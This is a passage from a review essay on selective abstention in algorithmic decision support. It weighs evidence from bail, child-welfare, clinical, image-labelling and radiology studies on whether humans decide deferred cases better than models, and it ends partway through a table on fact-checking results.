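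These results are consistent with the bail study, which compares people to a working algorithm, while the child-welfare studies show how people respond when an algorithm malfunctions. Workers still had the family's correct history in the county's database, and they had heard the call. Even if they were less accurate than the tool when it was working, they could notice that it had missed three earlier reports about the same child.

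A history full of zeros looks the same to a model as no history, so the fault could produce a low score with no sign of uncertainty. Selective abstention based on an uncertainty threshold would then still have shown workers the prediction. The workers' success is good evidence for letting people override confident predictions, a safeguard that abstention doesn't provide.

The hotline did have a group of cases much closer to deferred ones. The tool was designed to give no score when it had too little information, which happened in about 7.5% of reports, so workers decided these without a prediction. Fogliato and colleagues reasonably left them out of a study of overrides, but these reports would be the most useful cases for testing abstention.

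Parole officers' overrides show that a good result can easily come from something other than good prediction. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were close to the boundary between two supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and more lenient supervision in 941.

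| Officer's decision | Cases | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell, using what they describe as random assignment of officers, concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect. But stricter supervision may reduce reoffending for anyone who receives it. To show that officers chose well, Assamidanov and Powell would have to find that supervision helped the people the officers picked more than it would have helped others with the same score. A loan officer's override is easier to interpret, because approving a loan usually has less effect on whether the borrower can repay it than supervision has on reoffending.

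### From overrides to deferred cases

To apply this evidence to selective abstention, it helps to write the gain from deferral in terms of disagreements. Suppose that, on the cases the model is uncertain about, an unaided person would disagree with the model on a share $d$ and be right in a share $r$ of those disagreements. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases cancel out. The model's error rate on the deferred cases minus the person's is then

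$$m_D - u_D = d\,(2r - 1)$$

Under the automation design, deferral reduces errors only if $r$ is above one half. In the running example, the model errs on 70 of 200 uncertain cases. If staff would disagree with it on 60 of the 200 and be right on 35 of those, they prevent 35 errors and introduce 25, reducing the total from 70 to 60.

Override studies don't measure $r$ itself, because they usually combine overrides of confident and uncertain predictions, and because the people in them have seen the algorithm's advice.

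Combining the predictions can make people look worse than they would be on deferred cases. Against a calibrated model, someone who disagrees at random is right 42% of the time when the model gives a probability of 0.58, but only 15% of the time when it gives 0.85. An office whose staff often override confident predictions can therefore have a poor overall record even if its staff do well on close calls. The opposite can also happen, especially if the model's confident predictions suffer from faulty data. Two invented offices, each with 100 overrides, show both possibilities:

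| Overrides of | Office A: correct | Office B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 12 of 60 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Uncertain predictions | 22 of 40 (55%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All predictions | 34 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

If staff would make decisions that differ from the same predictions even without seeing them, deferring uncertain cases to staff reduces errors in office A and increases them in office B. Someone who saw only the bottom row would recommend deferring these cases in office B but not in office A.

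Many of the overrides in the bail study were probably in cases that a typical uncertainty threshold would not have deferred to a human. A rough calculation from the study's figures for released defendants gives a misconduct rate of about 14% for those the algorithm would release and 29% for those it would detain. These rates have entropies of about 0.59 and 0.87 bits, both below the invented bank's threshold of 0.9. In more than half of the overrides, the judge detained someone from the safer group. The judges' poor average record is therefore weaker evidence about the most uncertain cases than it first appears, although nothing in the study suggests that they did better on those.

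The effect of seeing the advice is harder to predict. Advice may remove weak disagreements. A loan officer who leans slightly towards refusing an applicant may see "low risk" and approve the loan, so that he overrides the advice only when he has a strong reason. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that recommendations can work this way. Bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for deciding one way or the other. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same idea, treating the recommendation as a default whose rejection has drawbacks for the decision-maker. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice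 may expect more blame if the release goes wrong.

If people override the model only when they have a strong reason, the accuracy of their overrides overstates how well they would do unaided. Suppose staff working unaided would disagree with the model on 60 of the 200 uncertain cases. In 20 of these they have a strong reason and are right 15 times. In the other 40 they lean only slightly against the model's answer and are right 16 times. When they see the prediction, they give up these 40 weak disagreements.

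| How the 200 uncertain cases are decided | Errors |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 |
| Staff who see the prediction and override it 20 times | 60 |
| Staff who don't see the prediction | 68 |

Humans are correct in 15 of 20 overrides, which is an excellent record. Yet deferral under the automation design prevents only 2 errors, and hiding the prediction under the advice design adds 8. People make good overrides with the help of the prediction, so an organisation that already allows overrides gets their benefit without having the model abstain. A strong override record can therefore be an argument against hiding predictions.

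Advice can also cause bad overrides. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes stop following its advice even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Someone who rejects a prediction out of distrust might have reached the right answer without seeing it. Override accuracy then understates how well people would do unaided, and hiding the prediction could help.

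The low-skill bail judges don't fit this pattern very well. Their mistakes seem to have come from irrelevant details in the report and from recent violent cases, and both would remain if the court hid the score. The judges also paid some attention to the algorithm, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges who perform worse than an algorithm while partly following it seem unlikely to outperform it by ignoring it, which counts against the automation design in that court. The study doesn't settle how they would do without the score, because every judge in it had the score.

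*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions, though it notes important gaps in the evidence. If that is right, judges make similar decisions on average with or without the aids, and override studies are a better guide to deferred decisions than the example of 200 cases suggests. But Albright's results show that an average can hide larger effects in close cases, the ones that abstention is most likely to affect.

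People may also override for reasons that the measured outcome doesn't capture. Fogliato and colleagues mention store managers who adjusted automatic stock orders to account for in-store handling costs, which the ordering system did not include. A sensible adjustment would look like a mistake if judged only by the system's target. The bail study largely avoids this problem because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In hiring, lending and child welfare, people may have several legitimate goals, so a poor override record needs more careful interpretation.

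### Reporting overrides by uncertainty

Researchers could make override studies much more informative about abstention by reporting override accuracy at each level of model uncertainty. For every case, they would record the model's probability, the recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. They would then group cases by probability and report how often people overrode the model in each group and how often they were right to. Overrides towards approval and towards refusal need separate figures, because one error usually does more harm than the other and because outcomes are often missing for only one type of override.

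Researchers could use the bail data to repeat the comparison at different levels of uncertainty, because the court's algorithm calculates a score from 0 to 30 for the risk of new arrest before reducing it to six levels. Dividing the cases by score would leave fewer for each judge and make the results less precise, but pooling the judges would help. If judges did as badly at the most uncertain scores as elsewhere, the case for sending them defendants with uncertain predictions would be weak. If they did well there, the average loss of 2.4 points would come from overrides of more confident predictions, and the court could restrict those overrides while leaving uncertain cases to the judge.

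Even a full table of this kind would cover only people who had seen the advice. To estimate how they would decide without it, a study also needs cases in the uncertain band where the prediction is missing for reasons unrelated to the case, such as a gradual introduction of the tool or randomisation. The unscored reports in Allegheny County don't meet this condition by themselves, because the tool couldn't score them for lack of information, and families with little on record may differ from the rest.

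## How people decide when told the model has withheld its prediction

The third premise behind selective abstention is that people who are told the model has abstained decide as well as they would without a model. Override studies can't test this premise because their participants have seen the model's advice.

The usual estimates of the gain from deferral depend on this premise. In the running example, deferring the 200 uncertain cases to staff who err on 30% of them reduces the errors from 70 to 60. If the notice raises their error rate to 36%, they make 72 errors, more than if the organisation had let the model decide. If it makes them more careful and their error rate falls to 25%, they make 50.

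### Clinicians treating breathless patients

Jabbour and colleagues tested the premise on 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat acute respiratory failure. A patient with this condition may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each has a standard treatment, so the clinicians made three separate treatment decisions for each patient. They worked online, on written cases based on 45 real patients:

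1. Each clinician decided three cases with no model.
2. The researchers then introduced a model that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.
3. Each clinician decided six more cases. A random 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions likely to do harm, while the remaining predictions stayed visible.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. A false negative is a patient who needed a treatment but didn't get it, and a false positive is a patient who got a treatment they didn't need.

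| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing the predictions significantly lowered accuracy. After an abstention, accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than with no model, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers sized the study to detect a 10-point drop in diagnostic accuracy, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. False negatives rose significantly, from 31% to 42%.

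Hiding the predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment. If these rates applied to 100 decisions where treatment was needed and 100 where it wasn't, clinicians would make 71 errors with no model, 96 when shown the predictions and 83 when told the model had withheld them. Compared with showing the predictions, withholding them would prevent 14 unnecessary treatments but add one missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. A hospital that gave missed treatment enough weight would gain nothing from hiding the predictions, even though nearly all of them were wrong.

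In practice, a hospital would also hide correct predictions more often than this system did. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold, and about 89% of the 28 they chose were wrong. A real system would have to choose using only an uncertainty score. In the bank's uncertain band, a calibrated model is right at least half the time, so hiding its predictions there would probably help less than it did in this experiment.

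The results for diagnosis, the preregistered main outcome, are more favourable to the premise. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% with no model, 53% with the predictions and 62% after an abstention. However, clinicians again seemed to lean towards "no" after an abstention. They missed 46% of the conditions patients had, up from 39% with no model, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of the conditions they didn't have, down from 28%. Neither change was statistically significant, but together they show how accuracy can stay the same while the type of error changes.

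With no model, clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses but only 31% of treatments, so they seem to have treated some patients as a precaution. When they were told the model had withheld its prediction, the two rates were closer, at 46% and 42%. The notice may have made clinicians less willing to treat a condition they doubted.

The cases without a model always came first, so clinicians may have decided the later ones differently because they were tired or had settled into a routine. The false negative rate rose almost equally whether clinicians saw the predictions or the notice, which an order effect could explain. On the conditions where clinicians saw mostly accurate predictions, false negatives fell slightly in the later cases. This is evidence against a general decline in performance, although the accurate predictions may have hidden one. Comparing the two random groups with each other avoids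 this problem, but the researchers tested each group only against the cases without a model.

Because of a fault in case selection, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without a model and later with one. Jabbour and colleagues found no effect on their results when they left out the second viewing. They had also excluded 13 respondents who finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and didn't reply to requests to confirm their medical training.

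### How clinicians may have read the notice

A clinician might take "the model defers to you" to mean that the model found no sign of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the group that would see the notice to choose its correct explanation before continuing, which was that the model may or may not have predicted the condition. But a clinician who chooses the right explanation can still be influenced by seeing no prediction beside "pneumonia".

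The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the hidden one. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and an abstention for pneumonia, the clinician has an obvious explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that this is a form of availability bias, in which people judge things more likely if they come to mind easily. This effect wouldn't arise in the same way with a loan application, where the model makes only one prediction.

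Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when told the model had abstained. The average difficulty rating on a four-point scale was 1.17 with no model, 1.20 with the model's predictions and 1.27 with the abstention notice. Clinicians may therefore have treated the notice as information about the case rather than as the absence of a model.

Previous experience with decision-support tools made a large apparent difference:

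| Clinicians | What they saw | Treatment accuracy | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 with experience | No model | 61% | 35% |
| | Predictions | 52% | 38% |
| | Notice | 61% | 37% |
| 181 without experience | No model | 64% | 30% |
| | Predictions | 52% | 43% |
| | Notice | 55% | 43% |

Experienced clinicians decided about as well after an abstention as with no model, but the others didn't. This suggests that training might make the third premise hold, but the study was too small to test for differences between such groups, and the researchers didn't run that test. The "experience" could also be slight, since 30 of the 78 said they used such tools rarely or never.

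Experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be men and physicians, so something other than experience may explain their results. Medical training alone doesn't seem to explain them. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% with no model to 54% after an abstention, while accuracy among nurse practitioners and physician assistants fell less, from 66% to 61%.

### Looking for animals in photographs

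An earlier experiment found that telling people a model has withheld its prediction can make them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had deferred, 20 under each of four messages. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right about exactly half.

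| Message with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred, without giving its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message. Bondi and colleagues suspect participants inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't record how long participants took.

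Participants may have looked less carefully at the images with no message than they would have without a model. They had already practised with the model, and these images were mixed with others marked as deferred. They didn't know that the model had deferred every image, so they may have assumed that the unmarked ones were easy. Some of the 3.5 points could come from this reduced effort, which wouldn't happen in an organisation without a model.

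The notice didn't solve the problem of cases that are hard for both people and models. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

Showing the prediction alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on images it got right. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people already agreed with the model. Without seeing its prediction, they agreed with it on about 70% of the images it got right and 45% of those it got wrong, so showing a wrong prediction could change more answers. If these effects stayed the same, the model would have to be right on more than 63% of images for its predictions to improve people's accuracy. The experiment fixed the model's accuracy at 50%,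 so the harm it found depends partly on the choice of images.

In the experiment, a good overall record also didn't carry over to deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues set their deferral rule using old labels from individual volunteers, who were right on 96.1% of a balanced set of images, compared with 97.2% for the model. The rule deferred only 1% of images. Participants were right on about 60% of the deferred images. They weren't the volunteers who had made the old labels, and the researchers had selected images that the model often got wrong, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much harder deferred images are.

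The two experiments gave different results on whether the notice helps. People judging the photographs answered a single question, while the clinicians made three linked decisions and could see some of the predictions. The main results for the photographs also combine missed animals with false sightings, so they could hide a shift towards "no" like the clinicians'. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold for other data or other groups of people. When two experts on the Serengeti images took the same survey, the notice helped both, but the messages affected them somewhat differently.

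### When the mix of cases changes

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants default. An officer who reads every file sees defaulters at about that rate. An officer who receives only the files in the model's uncertain band sees a much higher proportion, between 32% and 68% if the model is calibrated. The bank's records of officers' past accuracy on such applicants come from when these files were mixed with ordinary ones.

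Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured how three deferral rules changed the mix of cases sent to people. One rule used the model's highest class probability, and the other two also took human accuracy into account. The researchers trained the model on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). When the rules deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

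Most deferred X-rays could still be ones without a pneumothorax. If the condition is as common among new patients as in the training data, 1,000 X-rays would include 32 with a pneumothorax. The rules would defer 100 of the 1,000, including 12 to 15 with the condition. The radiologist would therefore see it in 12% to 15% of cases, about four times as often as before.

The researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data so that this class would dominate the deferred cases. With galaxy images, its share of those cases rose from about half to 90% under two of the rules and from 46% to 67% under the third. A bank might get a similar result if it trained its model when defaults were rare and kept using it in a recession.

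Pesenti and colleagues then tested how a lopsided set affects people. They told 226 participants that a model had deferred 150 galaxy images and asked them to classify each galaxy as smooth or non-smooth. All participants saw images from the same two pools, in different proportions.

| Images in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
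| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Participants did worse on a class of galaxy when it made up most of their set than when the set was balanced. For smooth galaxies, the odds of a correct answer were 2.19 times as high in the balanced set as in the mostly smooth one. For non-smooth galaxies, they were 1.89 times as high in the balanced set as in the mostly non-smooth one. Both differences were statistically significant.

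The type of set had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.735). The statistical model gives smooth and non-smooth galaxies equal weight, so better accuracy on the rarer class roughly cancels worse accuracy on the common one. But if each case counts once, as it would for an organisation, errors rose from 25% to about 35%, because most cases belong to the common class.

Participants may have expected the two answers to come up about equally often. Someone who has answered "smooth" twelve times in a row may doubt the thirteenth, as students do when the correct answer on a multiple-choice test is B many times in a row. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect. Pesenti and colleagues see support for this explanation in the lopsided sets, where participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong.

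However, in a set that is 90% smooth, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so changing the answer after one usually means switching to "non-smooth". That answer is often wrong because non-smooth galaxies are rare in the set. The pattern could therefore appear even if long runs didn't affect anyone's judgement. The lower accuracy on the common class is much better evidence that the mix of cases affected people.

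Research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found it in simulated airport screening and real breast-cancer screening. If it applies to deferred X-rays, radiologists might find a larger share of the pneumothoraces in a set where the condition is four times as common. The galaxy participants, by contrast, chose the rarer class too often. Which tendency is stronger may depend on what people expect to see, and the galaxy participants received no feedback that could have corrected their expectations.

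Everyone in the galaxy experiment knew that the model had deferred, so the experiment measures the effect of the mix of images, not the effect of being told about the deferral. It still undermines the premise, because people's accuracy on the same kinds of image depended on what else was in the set. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they didn't test whether this helps.

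### Recommendations as cover against blame

None of these participants would have been blamed for a bad decision, but a judge or loan officer might be. Albright studied bail recommendations in Kentucky, where a June 2011 law introduced them, and attributes their effect to the protection from blame they give judges.

Before the new law, court officers calculated a risk score from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, up to a score of 13. Defendants with a score of 14 or more got no recommendation. The score didn't change, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

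Judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before the law, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards. Some of this increase may have come from judges who hadn't previously asked about the risk level, which the law now required officers to give them. Albright therefore also compared defendants just below and just above the threshold, before and after the law. She estimated that judges had consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for this, she attributes 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation itself. This is a relative increase of 30–40%, because only 16% of defendants just above the threshold avoided money bail.

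The clearest cases are defendants accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious, so the official risk level gave judges almost no new information. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail if

$$pB < D$$

where $p$ is the probability of misconduct, $B$ is the blame the judge expects if it happens, and $D$ is the expected cost to the judge of requiring bail, which may keep the person in jail. If $B$ is 5 and $D$ is 1, the judge releases people with a risk below 20%. If a recommendation lowers $B$ to 4, the limit rises to 25%. The judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

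The results fit this model, but Albright didn't measure blame directly. Her other evidence is anecdotal. For example, New York judges said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites Hausman (2024), which found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after they removed release recommendations from their algorithm. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not be the only cause.

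If an approval recommendation gives a loan officer similar protection from blame, withholding it could make him more cautious even if he learned nothing new from the abstention. He would then refuse more applicants in the uncertain band, and most of his mistakes would go unseen because the lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). An abstention might even leave him more open to blame than having no model. If the woman with a probability of 0.58 defaulted, his manager could ask why he had approved someone the model hadn't recommended.

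Kentucky's high-risk defendants offer some evidence against this last possibility. After the law, they were the only group without a recommendation, but judges waived money bail for them about as often as before, as we would expect if the third premise were true. This evidence is limited because judges still heard that the risk was high, and the recommendation was missing because of that risk, not because the algorithm was uncertain. The data also cover less than three months before the law.

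### Workload, queues and loss of skill

People's accuracy also depends on how long they have been working. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly read 82.7% of normal mammograms as normal in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also examines data from people labelling simple photographs, and identifies nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session. Those nine were identified by their drop in accuracy, so they don't show how much a typical person tires.

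The galaxy participants' accuracy didn't change significantly during a short session of 150 images, which took about ten minutes. None of these measurements compares people who receive only uncertain cases with people who receive a normal mix, so they don't show whether deferral makes fatigue worse.

Mou and colleagues propose a form of learning to defer that adjusts to such changes by estimating the person's current accuracy from recent decisions. If the model is right on 65% of a group of cases, and an officer is right on 70% of them in the morning but 60% by late afternoon, the rule sends the officer these cases only in the morning. In tests with simulated experts, it gave higher accuracy than a rule that ignored time. Some simulations were based on how real photo labellers' accuracy declined, but no working radiologist or loan officer took part. The rule also needs to learn soon after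 each decision whether the person was right, which a bank may not know until a loan has run for years.

Queues matter mainly under the automation design, where staff receive only the deferred cases. In the simplest queueing model, with cases arriving at random and varying in length, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of cases staff can decide in a day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. Suppose a bank gets 100 applications a day and has one officer, who can decide 20.

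| Coverage | Applications deferred per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16 | a quarter of a day |
| 82% | 18 | half a day |
| 81% | 19 | one day |
| 80% or less | 20 or more | grows without limit |

This is only a calculation, but it shows why a small change in the threshold can overwhelm a small team. The officer can avoid the delay by spending less time on each file, but he may make more mistakes. Under the advice design, he decides all 100 applications whether or not the model abstains, so abstention adds to his work only if he takes longer without a prediction.

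Loss of skill could take much longer to appear. Under the automation design, an officer no longer sees the ordinary applications from which he learned what a reliable borrower looks like, and he may learn the results of his difficult decisions only years later. Under the advice design, he still reads ordinary applications, but he sees the model's answer too, so he practises unaided judgement only on the hardest ones. Either design could gradually raise the unaided error rate, on which the case for deferral depends. The experiments with clinicians, animal photographs and galaxies can't show whether this happens, because most participants finished in about half an hour or less.

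## What is lost when the prediction is withheld

Hiding an uncertain prediction also hides which way the model leans and how strongly, which casts doubt on the fourth premise behind selective abstention, that nothing helpful is lost. At the invented bank, predictions of 0.35 and 0.65 have the same entropy, 0.93 bits, so the loan officer gets the same notice for both applicants.

Either fact could change his decision. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and the officer has evidence of his own, independent of the model's, that would put this applicant's chance of repaying at 40%. He approves anyone above 50%. If the model's prediction is 0.65, he can combine the two by multiplying the odds:

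$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx 1.24$$

Odds of 1.24 to 1 equal a 55% chance, so he should approve. With a prediction of 0.55 the chance would be 45%, and with 0.35 it would be 26%, so he should refuse. If he sees only the notice, he refuses in all three cases.

One argument for the policy is that it hides the least informative predictions. When half of applicants repay, an officer who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an applicant will. A prediction of 0.65 removes 0.07 bits of it, and a prediction of 0.85 removes 0.39. The officer can also learn from the notice alone. If 95% of applicants repay, an officer who understands the bank's threshold can infer from the notice that this applicant's chance of repaying is only between 32% and 68%. The exact figure adds much less information than the notice does.

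### Why an ideal decision-maker loses nothing by looking

A general result usually credited to the statistician David Blackwell (1953) is that an ideal decision-maker never does worse, on average, with more information. Let $s$ be what the person learns from the case, $x$ the model's prediction, $y$ the outcome and $a$ the decision. Then

$$\max_{a(s,x)} P(a=y)\;\ge\;\max_{a(s)} P(a=y)$$

The right side is the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the person's own information, and the left side is the accuracy of the best rule that can also use the prediction. Anyone who sees the prediction can ignore it, so every rule on the right is also available on the left.

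In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that an organisation that cares only about accuracy would show ideal decision-makers every prediction and automate nothing, because they would do at least as well as the model on every kind of case. Hiding a prediction can therefore improve decisions only if people fall short of this ideal.

Real decision-makers can fall short in several ways. An ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the model and her own judgement are and how much the two overlap, and she works equally hard whether or not she sees a prediction. A real officer who sees a prediction may spend less time on the file. That could be sensible for him if he values the time saved more than a little accuracy, but it would still leave the bank with more errors.

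### Two hundred uncertain cases

In the running example, results on the 200 uncertain cases depend heavily on how people use the prediction. The model is right on 65% of these cases. Staff feel sure about 100 of them and get 80% of those right. They get 60% of the other 100 right.

| How staff use the prediction | Errors when sure | Errors when unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't see it | 20 | 40 | 60 |
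| They follow it only when unsure | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| They always follow it | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Hiding the predictions adds 5 errors if staff would have used them well and prevents 10 if staff would have followed them blindly. Hiding them therefore reduces errors if more than a third of the staff would have followed them blindly and the rest would have used them well.

The gain of 5 disappears if staff can't tell when to rely on the model. Suppose they are right on 70% of cases whether or not they feel sure. If they follow the model whenever they feel unsure, they make 30 errors on the half where they feel sure and 35 on the other half, for a total of 65. Without the prediction, they would have made 60.

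The table also assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not the person feels sure, so it is right on 65% of each half. If the same cases are hard for both, the model will do worse on the half where staff feel unsure and need its help. In every row below, the model is still right on 65% of all 200 cases.

| Model's accuracy when staff are sure | Model's accuracy when staff are unsure | Errors if staff follow it only when unsure |
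|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 55 |
| 70% | 60% | 60 |
| 85% | 45% | 75 |

In the last row, the sensible-looking rule of following the model only when unsure leads to more errors than the staff alone (60) or the model alone (70) would make. Staff who knew about the overlap would do the reverse, following the model only when they felt sure, and would make 55 errors.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that this kind of failure is always possible. As Nalisnick and colleagues summarise it, no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining calibrated probabilities can guarantee a result at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two sources. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, because an ideal decision-maker knows how the two sources are related and can choose a rule to suit. The theorem applies to rules chosen without that knowledge.

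Sargeant and colleagues claim that an uncertain prediction near the threshold can anchor a better decision, but they give no data for this. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe anchoring as a bias that pulls judges towards any score they have seen. Two large experiments give a better idea of which effect is stronger.

### Radiologists who saw the predictions

The first experiment supports hiding uncertain predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays for two broad kinds of abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an algorithm's probability for each abnormality, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm didn't have. An abnormality counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability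 above 50%.

The algorithm was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC, which here is the chance of ranking a patient with the abnormality above one without it, was 0.85. Statistically combining the algorithm's predictions with a radiologist's gave an AUROC of 0.88. Seeing the predictions also moved the radiologists' own probabilities closer to the algorithm's, narrowing the average gap by 18%.

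Yet the predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average, whereas clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that an abnormality was absent. When the algorithm's predicted probability was in the middle range, radiologists estimated probabilities less accurately and made more wrong decisions with the prediction than without it. Offering a random subset of the radiologists bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

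To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

$$\text{reported log-odds} = b\times(\text{evidence from the algorithm}) + d\times(\text{own log-odds})$$

An ideal decision-maker would have $b = d = 1$. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the algorithm far too little weight. But this mistake can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who only underweights good advice still improves their judgment, just by less than they could.

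The harm came from a second mistake, treating the algorithm's prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, then learns that the algorithm's figure is 40%. Because 40% is well above 20%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises her probability to about 56%. But the algorithm's figure already reflects the shadow. If the algorithm usually gives 60% for X-rays with shadows like this one, 40% is evidence against disease, and she should have lowered her probability.

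In 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as independent implied a move in the wrong direction, as in this example, and average error rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the implied move was in the right direction and not too large, and error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the implied move was too large, and error rose by 0.032. These effects roughly cancel out, so average error hardly changed overall.

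The researchers then calculated which cases should go to the algorithm alone, to an unaided radiologist or to a radiologist with the prediction. The best policy rarely gave radiologists the prediction. If missing an abnormality is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should work without the prediction. This supports the fourth premise for these radiologists and this algorithm. But the unaided radiologists hadn't received a notice that the algorithm had abstained, so the result leaves out any harm from such a notice. The experiment with breathless patients suggests that this harm could be considerable.

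The bank's officer is in a similar position if he has only the application form. He may count two missed payments once when he reads the form and again when he sees a low prediction based on them. If his evidence comes from a phone call to the applicant's employer, he has less to count twice, and the prediction is more likely to help.

### Fact-checkers who saw the predictions

The second experiment, in Agarwal and colleagues' study of fact-checking, found no harm and hardly any benefit from showing uncertain predictions. Participants recruited online judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true, and participants could look things up. The predictions came from GPT-4o, now several generations old, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

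In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw every prediction. The researchers used their answers to estimate $V(x)$, the chance that a person is right about a statement after seeing a probability of $x$ that it is true. The shape of this curve determines whether hiding predictions helps. Suppose there are two statements, with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6. If people see the predictions, their average accuracy is

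$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(0.4)+\tfrac{1}{2}V(0.6)$$

If decision-makers know only that the two predictions average 0.5, their expected accuracy is $V(0.5)$. Hiding the predictions improves accuracy only if $V(0.5)$ is higher than their average accuracy when they see the predictions, which requires the curve to bulge upwards in the middle. This could happen if people worked much harder when they had no exact figure to rely on.

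The estimated curve had no such bulge. People who saw a probability of 0.5 were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model, and their accuracy rose as the prediction moved away from 0.5. But they did worse than the model when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The best policy was therefore to let the model decide those statements alone and have people decide the rest after seeing its prediction. The range left to people happens to be almost exactly the invented bank's uncertain band.

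The calculation assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, so the researchers tested it on new participants. Before the test, they committed to an amended plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), under which 2,000 people would judge eight statements under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
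|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | No predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | Every prediction | 72.3% |
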